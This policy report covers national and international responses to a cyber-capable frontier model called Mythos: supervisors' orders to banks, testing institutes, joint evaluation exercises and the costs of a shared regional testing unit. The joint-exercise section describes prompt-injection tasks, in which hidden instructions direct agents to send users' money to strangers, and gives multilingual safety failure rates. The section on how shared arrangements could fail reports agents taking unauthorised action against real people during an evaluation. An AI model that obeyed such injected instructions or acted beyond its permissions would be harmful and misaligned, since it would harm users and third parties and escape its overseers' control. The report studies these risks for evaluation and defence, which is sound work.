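| Japan | Financial Services Agency and Bank of Japan | 22 May | Within about a month, prepare to shut down important services if needed to contain an attack |
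| Hong Kong | Securities and Futures Commission | 2 June | Current lists of exposed systems, patching, detection and recovery |
| India | Reserve Bank of India | Deadline 30 June | A board-approved assessment of weaknesses and a plan to repair them |
| Euro area | European Central Bank | Deadline 31 October | A detailed plan for dealing with AI-enabled attacks |
| Ghana | Bank of Ghana | 28 November | Tools that detect and block suspicious payments immediately |

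None of these demands depends on a model's test score. A bank has to list its systems and repair them whether Mythos completes a simulated attack three times in ten or six times in ten. The numbers in the orders are deadlines, some of them very short. India's CERT-In, for example, called for repairs to critical internet-facing flaws within 12 hours.

SAPinsider calls the measures in the first five places binding, but they include advisories, an open letter and a joint request. Banks seldom ignore their supervisors, so whether a measure is binding may matter little in practice. It matters more for a government that wants to copy these measures, because banks are more likely to follow a request from the Bank of Japan than the same request from a supervisor that rarely inspects them.

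Supervisors could write such rules without having used the model. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they didn't need the most advanced models to improve their defences. South Korea acted before its internet security agency, KISA, joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing on 3 June. The government called an emergency meeting of its National Security Council on 13 May, and on 29 May it announced a channel for sending 28,000 companies information on flaws and patches.

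South Korea changed one rule so that companies could use foreign AI. Financial firms had to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which stopped them from using AI tools that run in the cloud. In late May the financial regulator relaxed this requirement for cybersecurity work at qualifying firms. Developers influenced this rule without proposing a threshold or publishing a test, because their best tools run on their own servers and a country that wants to use them may have to adjust its law.

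The United States has the leading developers and a testing institute, but it did not tighten its rules for banks' use of AI. On 17 April its bank regulators issued new guidance on the risks of the models that banks use, and left out generative AI and agents. The guidance concerns errors in banks' own models, so it was not a response to attackers using Mythos, but it shows that a state can have the technical capacity to regulate and choose not to.

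In Africa, domestic attacks and fraud prompted at least one of the strictest orders. Bank of Ghana governor Johnson Asiama told banks to install real-time fraud blocking after attacks disrupted banking apps and payments. The central bank also temporarily lowered daily limits on accounts and mobile money. Asiama blamed "agent swarm" attacks, but Computer Crime Research Center's *Ghana Temporarily Cuts Bank and Mobile Money Limits After Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the central bank's written statement does not mention AI and that nobody has published technical evidence that AI was involved. Ghana's financial firms had already reported 48% more fraud cases in 2025 than in 2024. Blocking suspicious payments is a sensible response to that increase whether or not AI caused it.

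Nigeria's telecoms regulator introduced its cyber resilience framework in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the framework can't be a copy of anyone's response to the model. The regulator gave operators further guidance in August. By September the central bank was considering cyber risk when approving new financial products, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*. Nigeria's bigger problem may be a lack of data on attacks. The head of a local security association told Komolafe's conference audience that the country might be recording fewer than half of its cyber incidents.

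Brazil's central bank also seems to have been more concerned with local fraud. On 25 and 26 August, its financial stability committee discussed the year's serious cyber incidents, including how criminals had used crypto-assets to move stolen money. Banco Central do Brasil's *Ata da 66ª reunião do COMEF* (2026), the published minutes, mentions AI only in connection with investment. Brazil belongs to the FSB, so its officials had better access to information than those in most of Latin America, but membership evidently didn't put Mythos on this committee's agenda. The minutes cover a single meeting, and other departments may have discussed frontier AI.

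### Copying and international guidance

Many countries can adopt similar rules for the same reasons without copying one another. Supervisors read the same news in April, and most of them turned to measures that security specialists had recommended for years. Copying would be clear only if one supervisor cited or repeated another's text.

South Africa is a better example of voluntary borrowing than Cyprus. Tshazibana used the FSB's categories to explain the risks to her industry, and her agency later commented on an FSB draft, broadly agreeing with its account of the benefits and risks (South African Reserve Bank Prudential Authority's *Response to Consultation*). Cyprus comes close, since its central bank passed on a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, and told banks to take all necessary measures. But Cyprus belongs to the euro area, so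 its banks are legally subject to the ECB's demands.

That draft set out 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve chaired the responsible committee, and Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank led the work on AI. Both countries have institutes that test models, but their officials would probably have held such posts without any AI institute, because both countries are major financial centres.

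The Financial Stability Board (2026) wrote in June that it had not intended the practices as an international standard or designed them for the new risks from frontier models. In the final version, published on 15 October, it asked for closer human supervision of AI agents. Firms should decide in advance when an agent needs a person's approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. This resembles a threshold, but each bank sets its own, based on how risky the agent's task is. The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees".

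In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers dated 28 August, Bailey pointed out that many countries have no procedures for the development, release and use of advanced models, as InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026) reports. He wanted governments to support safe release "on a global basis", according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. The Financial Stability Board can't order a government to do this, and few G20 members have a frontier developer to regulate. The board promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

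### The network of testing institutes

If testing leads to rules anywhere, it probably does so in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African founder, and the founders did not include China or any country in Latin America or South Asia.

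In February 2026 the network published a consensus on automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores most of a test. A model's score depends on the token budget and other settings, so a shared method would make results easier to compare and harder for a developer to dismiss.

But institutes can agree on how to measure an ability without agreeing on how much of it is acceptable. For example, two institutes might both find that a model completes a simulated attack in 30% of attempts, but disagree on whether its developer should be allowed to sell it. The network has no power to decide this for its members, let alone for developers or for countries outside it.

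The consensus also came two months before Mythos, so it could have guided the supervisors' response. But as far as is known, they gave other reasons. Singapore's central bank named two products, and the Hong Kong regulator cited a rise in cyber incidents. The network's influence would probably show up first in contracts and technical standards, which take years to write, so it is too early to say that its work will have no effect on rules.

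Kenya's membership shows that a country can join before it has a testing institute. Membership lets its officials learn about testing methods early and object to them. To propose a better method, they would need people who have run the tests.

### The EU's legal powers and its wait for access

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos. But the European Commission could enforce these duties only from August 2026, as Just Security points out, so it could not punish a breach when the alarm over Mythos began in April 2026.

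Neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The code of practice also lists cyber offence among the risks that developers must assess, but lets each developer define its own risk levels. The developer therefore proposes the threshold, measures its model against it and decides whether the result is acceptable. The Commission can challenge that decision, but without its own tests it would have to rely mostly on the developer's documents.

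The EU has even less legal power over a withheld model, because the Act applies only to models on the European market. All the partners that Anthropic named in April were American, so the company could have argued that Mythos Preview wasn't on that market. A developer that keeps its most dangerous model out of Europe may escape the EU's rules for it, although someone who stole the model could still use it to attack European banks.

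Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access in June, but the US order soon blocked it. The EU's large market and its law may have made Anthropic more willing to cooperate, but neither protected ENISA's access from a US decision.

European authorities achieved more with their powers over banks. The ECB told banks to protect internet-facing systems, including open-source components, and to fix known flaws faster. It postponed a separate survey of their technology so they could concentrate on this work. Rodríguez Fernández reports that Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board, said lack of access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction". Making these demands required staff, a deadline and the power to inspect, all of which the ECB had before Mythos.

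Spain shows how much easier it is to create a legal authority than a technical one. It set up the EU's first national AI supervision agency, but Rodríguez Fernández finds that Spain has far fewer technical resources than the larger central banks.

California has gone further than the EU in writing a specific threshold into law, though its threshold is based on harm. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and defines catastrophic risk by reference to 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report how they are reducing such risks, but the state can't stop them from releasing a model. Lawmakers could set this threshold without a laboratory to test models, but someone still has to estimate whether a given model could cause that much harm, and under this law the developer makes the first estimate.

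### The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Countries without testing institutes have most of the votes at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report each year on the evidence, without prescribing policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

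The vote shows that a majority can set up an institution over American objections, but it doesn't give that institution access to American models. The panel can't require Anthropic to answer a question, so its experts have to rely on published research and whatever developers choose to share. It could still help a ministry in Nepal or Bolivia that has no specialists of its own understand why two published scores differ.

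The Global Dialogue is open to all UN members and met in Geneva in July 2026. Members can exchange views there but can't adopt binding rules. Before it met, Singapore, Japan and India had already told their banks to act, so it can't have prompted those measures. The mandates of the panel and the dialogue leave out military uses of AI, which excludes some of the most capable attackers.

A third UN forum deals with how states behave in cyberspace. Governments agreed in July 2025 to make these talks permanent, after more than two decades of temporary groups. All UN members can take part, and they decide by consensus, so a small state such as Fiji can block a decision, just as the United States or China can, but it cannot impose new rules.

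The permanent forum inherits 11 voluntary norms from 2015. Under one of them, states should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and share information on remedies. This norm applies well to the flaws that Mythos found, since it doesn't matter whether a person or a model discovers them. Bangladesh could cite it when asking the United States for a warning. But the norm is addressed to states, and a company knew about these flaws first. The report that founded the forum notes that AI could help attackers but sets no limits on models.

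In July 2025 China proposed a different route, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states (about 15% of the UN's membership) have since founded. It can bind only the states that join it, so it has no authority over Anthropic or OpenAI. Its influence on cyber rules would have to come through China, which can regulate Moonshot and other makers of the strongest open-weight models. The other members would gain a say over those models only if China let them influence its decisions.

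Work on common standards in China already includes some Southern experts. Sri Lanka's national response team and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, contributed to the World Internet Conference study of 24 countries. The study recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The contributors could comment on these ideas but were not in the writing group. As in the Western institutes, the countries with the most technical staff prepared the text.

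### Law, market size and votes as substitutes

Domestic law is the best substitute for technical capacity when the regulated organisation is a local bank or power company. The Bank of Ghana tightened limits within days of an attack it could not fully explain. It will later need better evidence to judge whether the limits worked and when to lift them, but that evidence is in Ghana's own payment records.

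The same law gives Ghana much less leverage over a foreign developer than it gives the EU, because Ghana's market is small. Several small states could gain leverage by adopting one law and enforcing it together, as EU members do, but their combined market would still give them little protection against a US export order.

Votes help countries decide what should count as harm, and they can keep a question on the agenda after rich countries have lost interest. But they do little to establish facts. A majority in the General Assembly can't determine, for example, whether a developer's safeguards block 99% of attacks, as the developer claims, or only 70%.

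Only testers can check such a claim, and some experts want to give them more power. Rodríguez Fernández proposes requiring independent institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States, to test any frontier model before its developer offers it to the world's most important banks. That would in effect let the institutes make rules, because an unfavourable result in London or Washington could keep a product off the market. Spanish banks do a lot of business in Latin America and Turkey, so the decision would also affect customers in Mexico City and Istanbul.

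Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund makes a milder suggestion in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026). He notes that expertise is especially scarce in emerging markets and advises supervisors to consider using specialised outside institutions to assess complex AI systems. A supervisor in Zambia would then get a better assessment than it could produce alone. But the outside institution would choose what to test, and its choices could gradually become Zambia's standards.

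For now, testers have less power than either idea implies. Britain's institute has some of the best specialists in the world, but it couldn't make Anthropic submit Mythos 5.1 for testing in September. The US government forced a model off the market in June without a published evaluation or a capability threshold. Its power came from export controls and from Anthropic being an American company.

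## Proposals for shared evaluation and access, and whether they can work

Proposals for shared evaluation depend on at least one of two hopes. States that could never afford their own teams to test frontier models might be able to fund one together, and an AI company that ignored each government separately might listen to them as a group.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, on the OECD's AI policy website, notes that countries other than the United States and China together have substantial computing infrastructure and most of the world's top researchers, and argues for building frontier models jointly. Testing models built by others would cost far less. But much of the expertise is in richer countries, so poorer states would gain only if richer ones let them take part.

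Chatham House describes a choice for middle powers, countries with some international influence but no AI industry to rival the American or Chinese one. They can coordinate with each other, or they can align with a superpower, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for models and infrastructure. Alignment can bring benefits, such as the nationwide chatbot access that OpenAI offered the United Arab Emirates. But it doesn't guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis, and Chatham House sees only a weak link between building AI infrastructure and cyber defence. India's experience fits this view, since its response team, CERT-In, waited a long time for Mythos even though India had joined a US-led technology group.

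Chatham House therefore prefers coordination. It wants the existing network of AI institutes to share information about threats and support response teams that can work across borders. It also suggests that countries negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, because the companies need governments and users to trust them and would suffer from a crisis that disrupted whole economies. Switzerland, Singapore and the United Kingdom could host private diplomatic channels for emergencies.

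Tuhu Nugraha, writing in Modern Diplomacy, proposes a Digital Non-Aligned Movement, named after the Cold War group of states that joined neither the American nor the Soviet bloc. It is meant specifically for the Global South. He wants it to become a shared early-warning system, in which members map possible crises together and compare weaknesses in their critical sectors.

Nugraha's early-warning system would work better for attacks that have begun than for models that nobody outside the company that developed them has seen. As far as is known, none of the likely members learned of Mythos before Anthropic announced it, so they could not have warned one another in April. They could share what they see in their own networks. When developers told CERT-In that their agents had reused exposed credentials in Indian systems, a similar warning to Bangladesh or Sri Lanka might have prompted useful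 checks there.

Bargaining as a bloc is difficult. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that developers and the US government have several reasons to favour trusted or American buyers. Rivals can train their own models on a frontier model's answers, criminals can misuse it, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. Leicht argues in *cut off* that serving another country is expensive because the best models keep getting more costly to run. If so, developers can't easily serve the millions of new customers a bloc would offer. Test access would need much less computing power and might be easier to win.

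Large markets may also prefer to bargain alone. The Strategic Foresight Group's *India's AI Gambit* recommends giving India's National Security Council a central role in AI policy. A government that treats AI mainly as a national security matter will probably be slow to share its test results with its neighbours. Southern states also depend on different suppliers, some on American cloud services and others on Chinese infrastructure. Cai and Guan expect looser, issue-by-issue cooperation, but they find that even this has so far produced mostly declarations and working groups, without money or joint purchases.

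A column in UN Today argues that a coalition of major powers agreeing on thresholds, evaluation standards and incident reporting is more promising than a worldwide treaty, which governments could hardly verify. A small coalition could move faster, but it would leave countries outside it, such as Kenya or Peru, no better off unless its members shared what they learned.

### What states could share

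People who propose sharing rarely specify who would host the work, pay for it, see the results and decide what to publish. The table's row on methods and tools describes what the network of institutes already does. The other rows give arrangements that look workable.

| What states share | Host | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | The institute that ran the test | That institute | Partner governments see the details, the public a summary | The institute, after removing anything that helps attackers |
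| Methods and tools | The network, with the UK as coordinator | Members, through their staff's time | Everyone | The network jointly |
| Staff and training | An established institute or regional body | Development banks and richer members | The host and the trainee's government, within secrecy rules | The host, with trainees as co-authors |
| A joint test centre | One member, under a treaty | All members, by a fixed formula | All members, except for flaws in one member's systems | The centre, and any member that wants to add its own analysis |
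| Access for vetted defenders | The developer or a cloud company | Users, with subsidies for poor ones | The owner of the system under examination | The owner, once the flaw has been repaired |
| Warnings and incident reports | A regional desk linked to national response teams | Members | Those who can repair the flaw get details, others get advice | The desk, once repairs are available |

Sharing test results is the cheapest way to help a regulator that can't run its own tests. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries start by comparing methods and running joint evaluations, then gradually move towards accepting one another's results. Evaluators should explain the limits of each test and distinguish what a model can do from the risk that remains after safeguards. A Thai bank supervisor could then use a Singaporean result without repeating the test, but would still have to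 decide what it meant for Thai banks.

Evaluation methods are easier to share because they reveal no secrets. The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is public, so institutes outside the network can use it too.

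Some tests need very little equipment. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of a small open-weight model with harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The test ran on one consumer computer in about two hours. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English requests and to 35 of the 375 requests in the other languages (9.3%). A machine translated the requests and another model judged the answers, so some of the difference may be error. The tested model is also far behind the frontier, and the experiment didn't measure hacking ability. But a ministry in Nigeria or the Philippines could already use this method to find problems that an English test misses.

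Cai and Guan want the World Bank, regional development banks, UN agencies and richer Southern countries to jointly finance an international fund for larger efforts. Within three years, the fund would put three to five certified technical staff in the regulators of each least developed country. There are about 40 such countries, so the programme would need roughly 120 to 200 people. Cai and Guan prefer resident training to short courses, and warn that equipment provided without maintenance money leaves a country dependent on the supplier when the project ends.

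They also propose at least one shared computing centre per region, each with 10,000 or more high-end chips and hours reserved for the poorest countries. With eight chips per server, 10,000 chips would require 1,250 servers, which alone would cost about $625 million at an illustrative $500,000 each. Such a centre could train models and run public services for a whole region, but a region that only wants to test models can do so with a server or two.

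Cai and Guan recommend that neighbouring states jointly buy cloud services and access to closed models, under contracts that let each government move its data, change suppliers and take over maintenance. Joint purchasing would give small buyers more bargaining power, but developers' current rules for restricted cyber models make shared use difficult. For example, a regional team that wanted to examine a member state's tax portal might have to apply to Anthropic as an independent testing firm.

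To warn each other about incidents, countries need agreed forms more than expensive technology. The World Internet Conference recommends common fields for every incident report, including the systems involved and the type and severity of harm. It also wants countries to report near misses, name specialists whom others can call, and set deadlines for responding. Its model for joint exercises is Polaris II, which the World Health Organization ran in April 2026 to test how countries would share information and move staff during a disease outbreak. A cyber version could start with a simulated attack on a payment system that several countries use.

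### The joint testing exercises

The network of institutes has published three joint exercises, the closest thing so far to working shared evaluation. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The network's account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers languages including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay.

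*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a third and larger exercise by the same nine members, on AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on hacking.

In Singapore's part, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools that could read files or send money. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. A model passed if it refused the harmful request or completed the innocent task without doing harm. On average, the larger model passed about 46% of the time and the smaller one 23%.

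Human annotators decided whether the agents had passed, and two other models judged the same records. One disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. In one case the humans failed an agent for moving money out of stolen accounts, while the judging models treated the task as harmless. Disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A regional unit in East Africa or South Asia therefore can't save money by leaving the scoring to a model, at least until somebody has checked the model's scores against the judgments of local speakers.

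The human annotators also disagreed with one another about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some marked every case as a pass or a fail, while others more often marked cases as impossible to assess. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. Both figures are for the same model and the same tasks, so even this small gap is a useful warning for anyone who wants to set a threshold at a precise percentage.

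Canada's testers also found that both models scored better on safety in Farsi than in English when an innocent request hid a malicious instruction. They concluded that the models were simply worse at carrying out the Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. A poorer country's government that sees a good safety score in its own language should therefore check whether the model could do the task at all.

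In the hacking part, the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. Raising the limit to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. The testers found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One set of instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Several teams reading the same records are more likely than one team to catch such mistakes.

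The finding on tokens didn't hold for later models. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a unit that copied the 2025 settings would have badly underestimated its ability. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might need higher token limits, and advised testers to try several limits on a few tasks first.

Kenya's part in the exercises grew. In the second exercise, its staff labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools the agents would use. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what every member did and found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the exercises. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own testing platform and supplied the scoring method.

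Lack of money doesn't fully explain this, since there is no record of Canada running a model either. Both countries may have chosen their roles. Still, Adan and colleagues have good reason to distinguish between contributing to a test and being able to repeat it. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but public records don't show that it has dedicated computing power or that Kenya could run its own ten tasks on a new model.

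Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, have direct access to models and computing power, and be free to publish separately and keep the tools it helped build. Access should last several years on written terms. Direct access would be expensive if every participant needed its own secure laboratory. Accounts that let each participant start tests on a shared system would provide much of the same control for less money, as long as the host couldn't block them.

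The exercises show that governments can write tasks together, compare judgements and publish their disagreements. They are weaker evidence that the same governments could handle a dangerous new model. The third report identifies its models only by letters and concentrates on methods, so a bank supervisor could not use the scores to judge a product. The United States, where the strongest developers are based, did not take part in that exercise.

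### What a unit for ten states would cost

Suppose ten states set up a regional unit with 20 simulated attacks. A model attempts each attack ten times, with 100 million tokens per attempt, or 20 billion tokens in total. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, testing each model would cost $500,000.

The real bill would probably be smaller. The UK institute puts the cost at roughly $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so 200 attempts would cost about $17,000, or $0.85 per million tokens. The average is probably low because an agent sends much of the same text to the model at every step, and developers charge less for repeated text.

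Newer models may cost more. The figures in the next table are based on list prices, with no discount for repeated text, and on the assumption that 99% of tokens are input.

| Model | Price per million input and output tokens | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 and $10 | $41,600 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $166,400 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 and $100 | $416,000 |

The unit would also want short tasks, to measure what a model can do when it fails the long ones. Repeating the 119 hacking tasks of the third joint exercise, with ten attempts at each, would use at most about 3 billion tokens and cost about $25,000 at the Mythos price. Testing five models a year on both sets would cost about $960,000.

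No published budget exists for a unit like this, so the other costs below are assumptions. Specialists earn $120,000 a year, because they could otherwise work for a foreign company, and other staff earn $60,000.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Model use, five models | $960,000 |
| 15 specialists to build tests, run them and secure the system | $1,800,000 |
| 10 analysts, one from each member state | $600,000 |
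| 5 managers, lawyers and administrators | $300,000 |
| Secure premises, staff screening and audits | $1,000,000 |
| Outside experts to build and time new simulated attacks | $1,000,000 |
| Two servers for open models, with electricity | $310,000 |
| Joint exercises, travel and a warning desk | $400,000 |
| Total | $6,370,000 |

If the states shared the cost equally, each would pay $637,000. A country of ten million people that spent as much per person on cybersecurity as India would have a cybersecurity budget of $10 million, and its share would be about 6% of that. If it built the unit alone, it would need nine fewer posted analysts and less travel, but it would still spend more than half of its budget.

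Salaries affect the total cost much more than the price of model use does. Doubling every salary would add $2.7 million a year, while doubling the price of model use would add less than $1 million. Finding staff may also be harder than funding them, since a region where few people can build a realistic simulated network may not find 15 of them at any salary it can afford.

Britain's first £100 million for its AI taskforce would pay for this unit for roughly 20 years. With so much less money, the unit could not match the British institute's work, but it could check a few important models, test them in regional languages and examine software that its members use.

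The number of attempts also limits what the unit could learn. Ten attempts at each of the 20 simulated networks would leave it as uncertain as the UK's AI Security Institute was about Mythos Preview in April. For the same money, the unit could make 100 attempts at each of two networks. Thirty successes on one would put the true success rate between about 21% and 40%, but the unit would learn nothing about the other 18 networks. The institute has released a free tool that stops a test once the estimate is steady and continues where it remains uncertain, which would help a small unit more than a rich one.

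### How shared arrangements could fail

The table rates how much damage each problem would do to each arrangement. The ratings are judgements, drawn mostly from the events of 2026.

| What states share | Leak | Developer refuses | Veto or export order | Main donor leaves | Members can't act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Medium | Large | Large | Small | Large |
| Methods and tools | Small | Small | Small | Small | Medium |
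| Staff and training | Small | Small | Medium | Large | Small |
| A joint test centre | Large | Large for closed models | Large for closed models | Large | Large |
| Access for vetted defenders | Medium | Large | Large | Medium | Large |
| Warnings and incident reports | Large before repairs | Medium | Medium | Small | Large |

A joint centre could leak secrets collected from governments that don't fully trust one another. Neither India nor Pakistan, for example, is likely to let a centre with analysts from the other country keep a list of flaws in its power grid. The centre should therefore send such findings only to the system's owner, share only totals with other members, and store each country's files separately. Developers can protect their models by keeping them on their own servers, which prevents the centre's staff from copying the weights but also limits what they can examine.

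An agent can also escape from a test. The AI Security Institute disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. If this can happen at one of the most experienced institutes, a new unit has to expect it too. The obvious precautions are to cut test networks off from the internet, give someone on every shift the power to stop a run, and agree in advance who will compensate a hospital if an agent damages it. A unit that can't afford these precautions shouldn't test strong cyber models.

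No member could force Anthropic or OpenAI to cooperate, and good relations don't guarantee that they will, as Britain's institute found with Mythos 5.1. Ten governments could make testing a condition of public contracts, so that ministries would buy only models that the unit had been able to examine for, say, 20 business days. A developer with little business in the region might give up those contracts instead. The unit would then have to test public versions with their safeguards on, study open-weight models in full, and rely on other institutes' results for the rest. It could start all three on its first day, so its opening shouldn't depend on a deal with a developer.

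The country hosting a shared evaluation unit might stop it from publishing an awkward result, or demand to see its files. A treaty could give the unit legal protection like that of development banks, and a second member country could keep copies of its tests and records. Hosting the unit in a country that trades with all sides would also help.

A regional treaty cannot overrule the US government, however, and a repeat of the June export order would cut off the unit along with every other foreign user. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says the American institute will also "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. ORF Middle East advises middle powers to plan exit options and make their systems work with more than one supplier. A test unit would do this by writing tests that run on American, Chinese and European models and by keeping copies of open weights. It could then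 continue working after an export order, but it would lose access to the closed American models that worry its members most.

**Dependence on one donor.** Adan and colleagues examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI or studied how others evaluate it, and all 12 ran on temporary resources. A benchmark called IrokoBench combined computing credits from five short-term sources. If one donor paid 60% of the regional unit's budget and then left, the members would have to find another $3.8 million a year, or $380,000 each. If each donor were limited to 25%, losing one would leave a gap of at most $1.6 million. Members should pay the core salaries themselves and use donations for work that can stop, such as creating new simulated attacks. If a developer provides free credits, it could also withdraw them after its own system gets a bad result.

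Evaluators can be independent on a small budget. Adan and colleagues found the most independence in two modest projects, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by South African researchers. Sunbird studied speech recognition with a foundation grant and about 20 hours of chip time. The South African team relied on its own hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. Both teams controlled their tests and could publish their findings. Neither had to persuade a frontier developer to share an unreleased model, which would have been much harder.

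A warning helps a member only if someone there can pass it on and someone else can repair the system. In the World Internet Conference study, only about 40% of the countries had stable arrangements for responding to and recovering from AI incidents. The regional unit should send practical instructions with every warning, such as which service to isolate first. It should also require each member to name an official who can be reached at night and has the authority to alert banks and hospitals.

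Before it tests any model, the unit could send every member a practice warning about a common web server and count how many banks and hospitals had received it a day later. A country that did badly would gain more by spending its $637,000 on its own response team, enough for about 16 people at $40,000 each.
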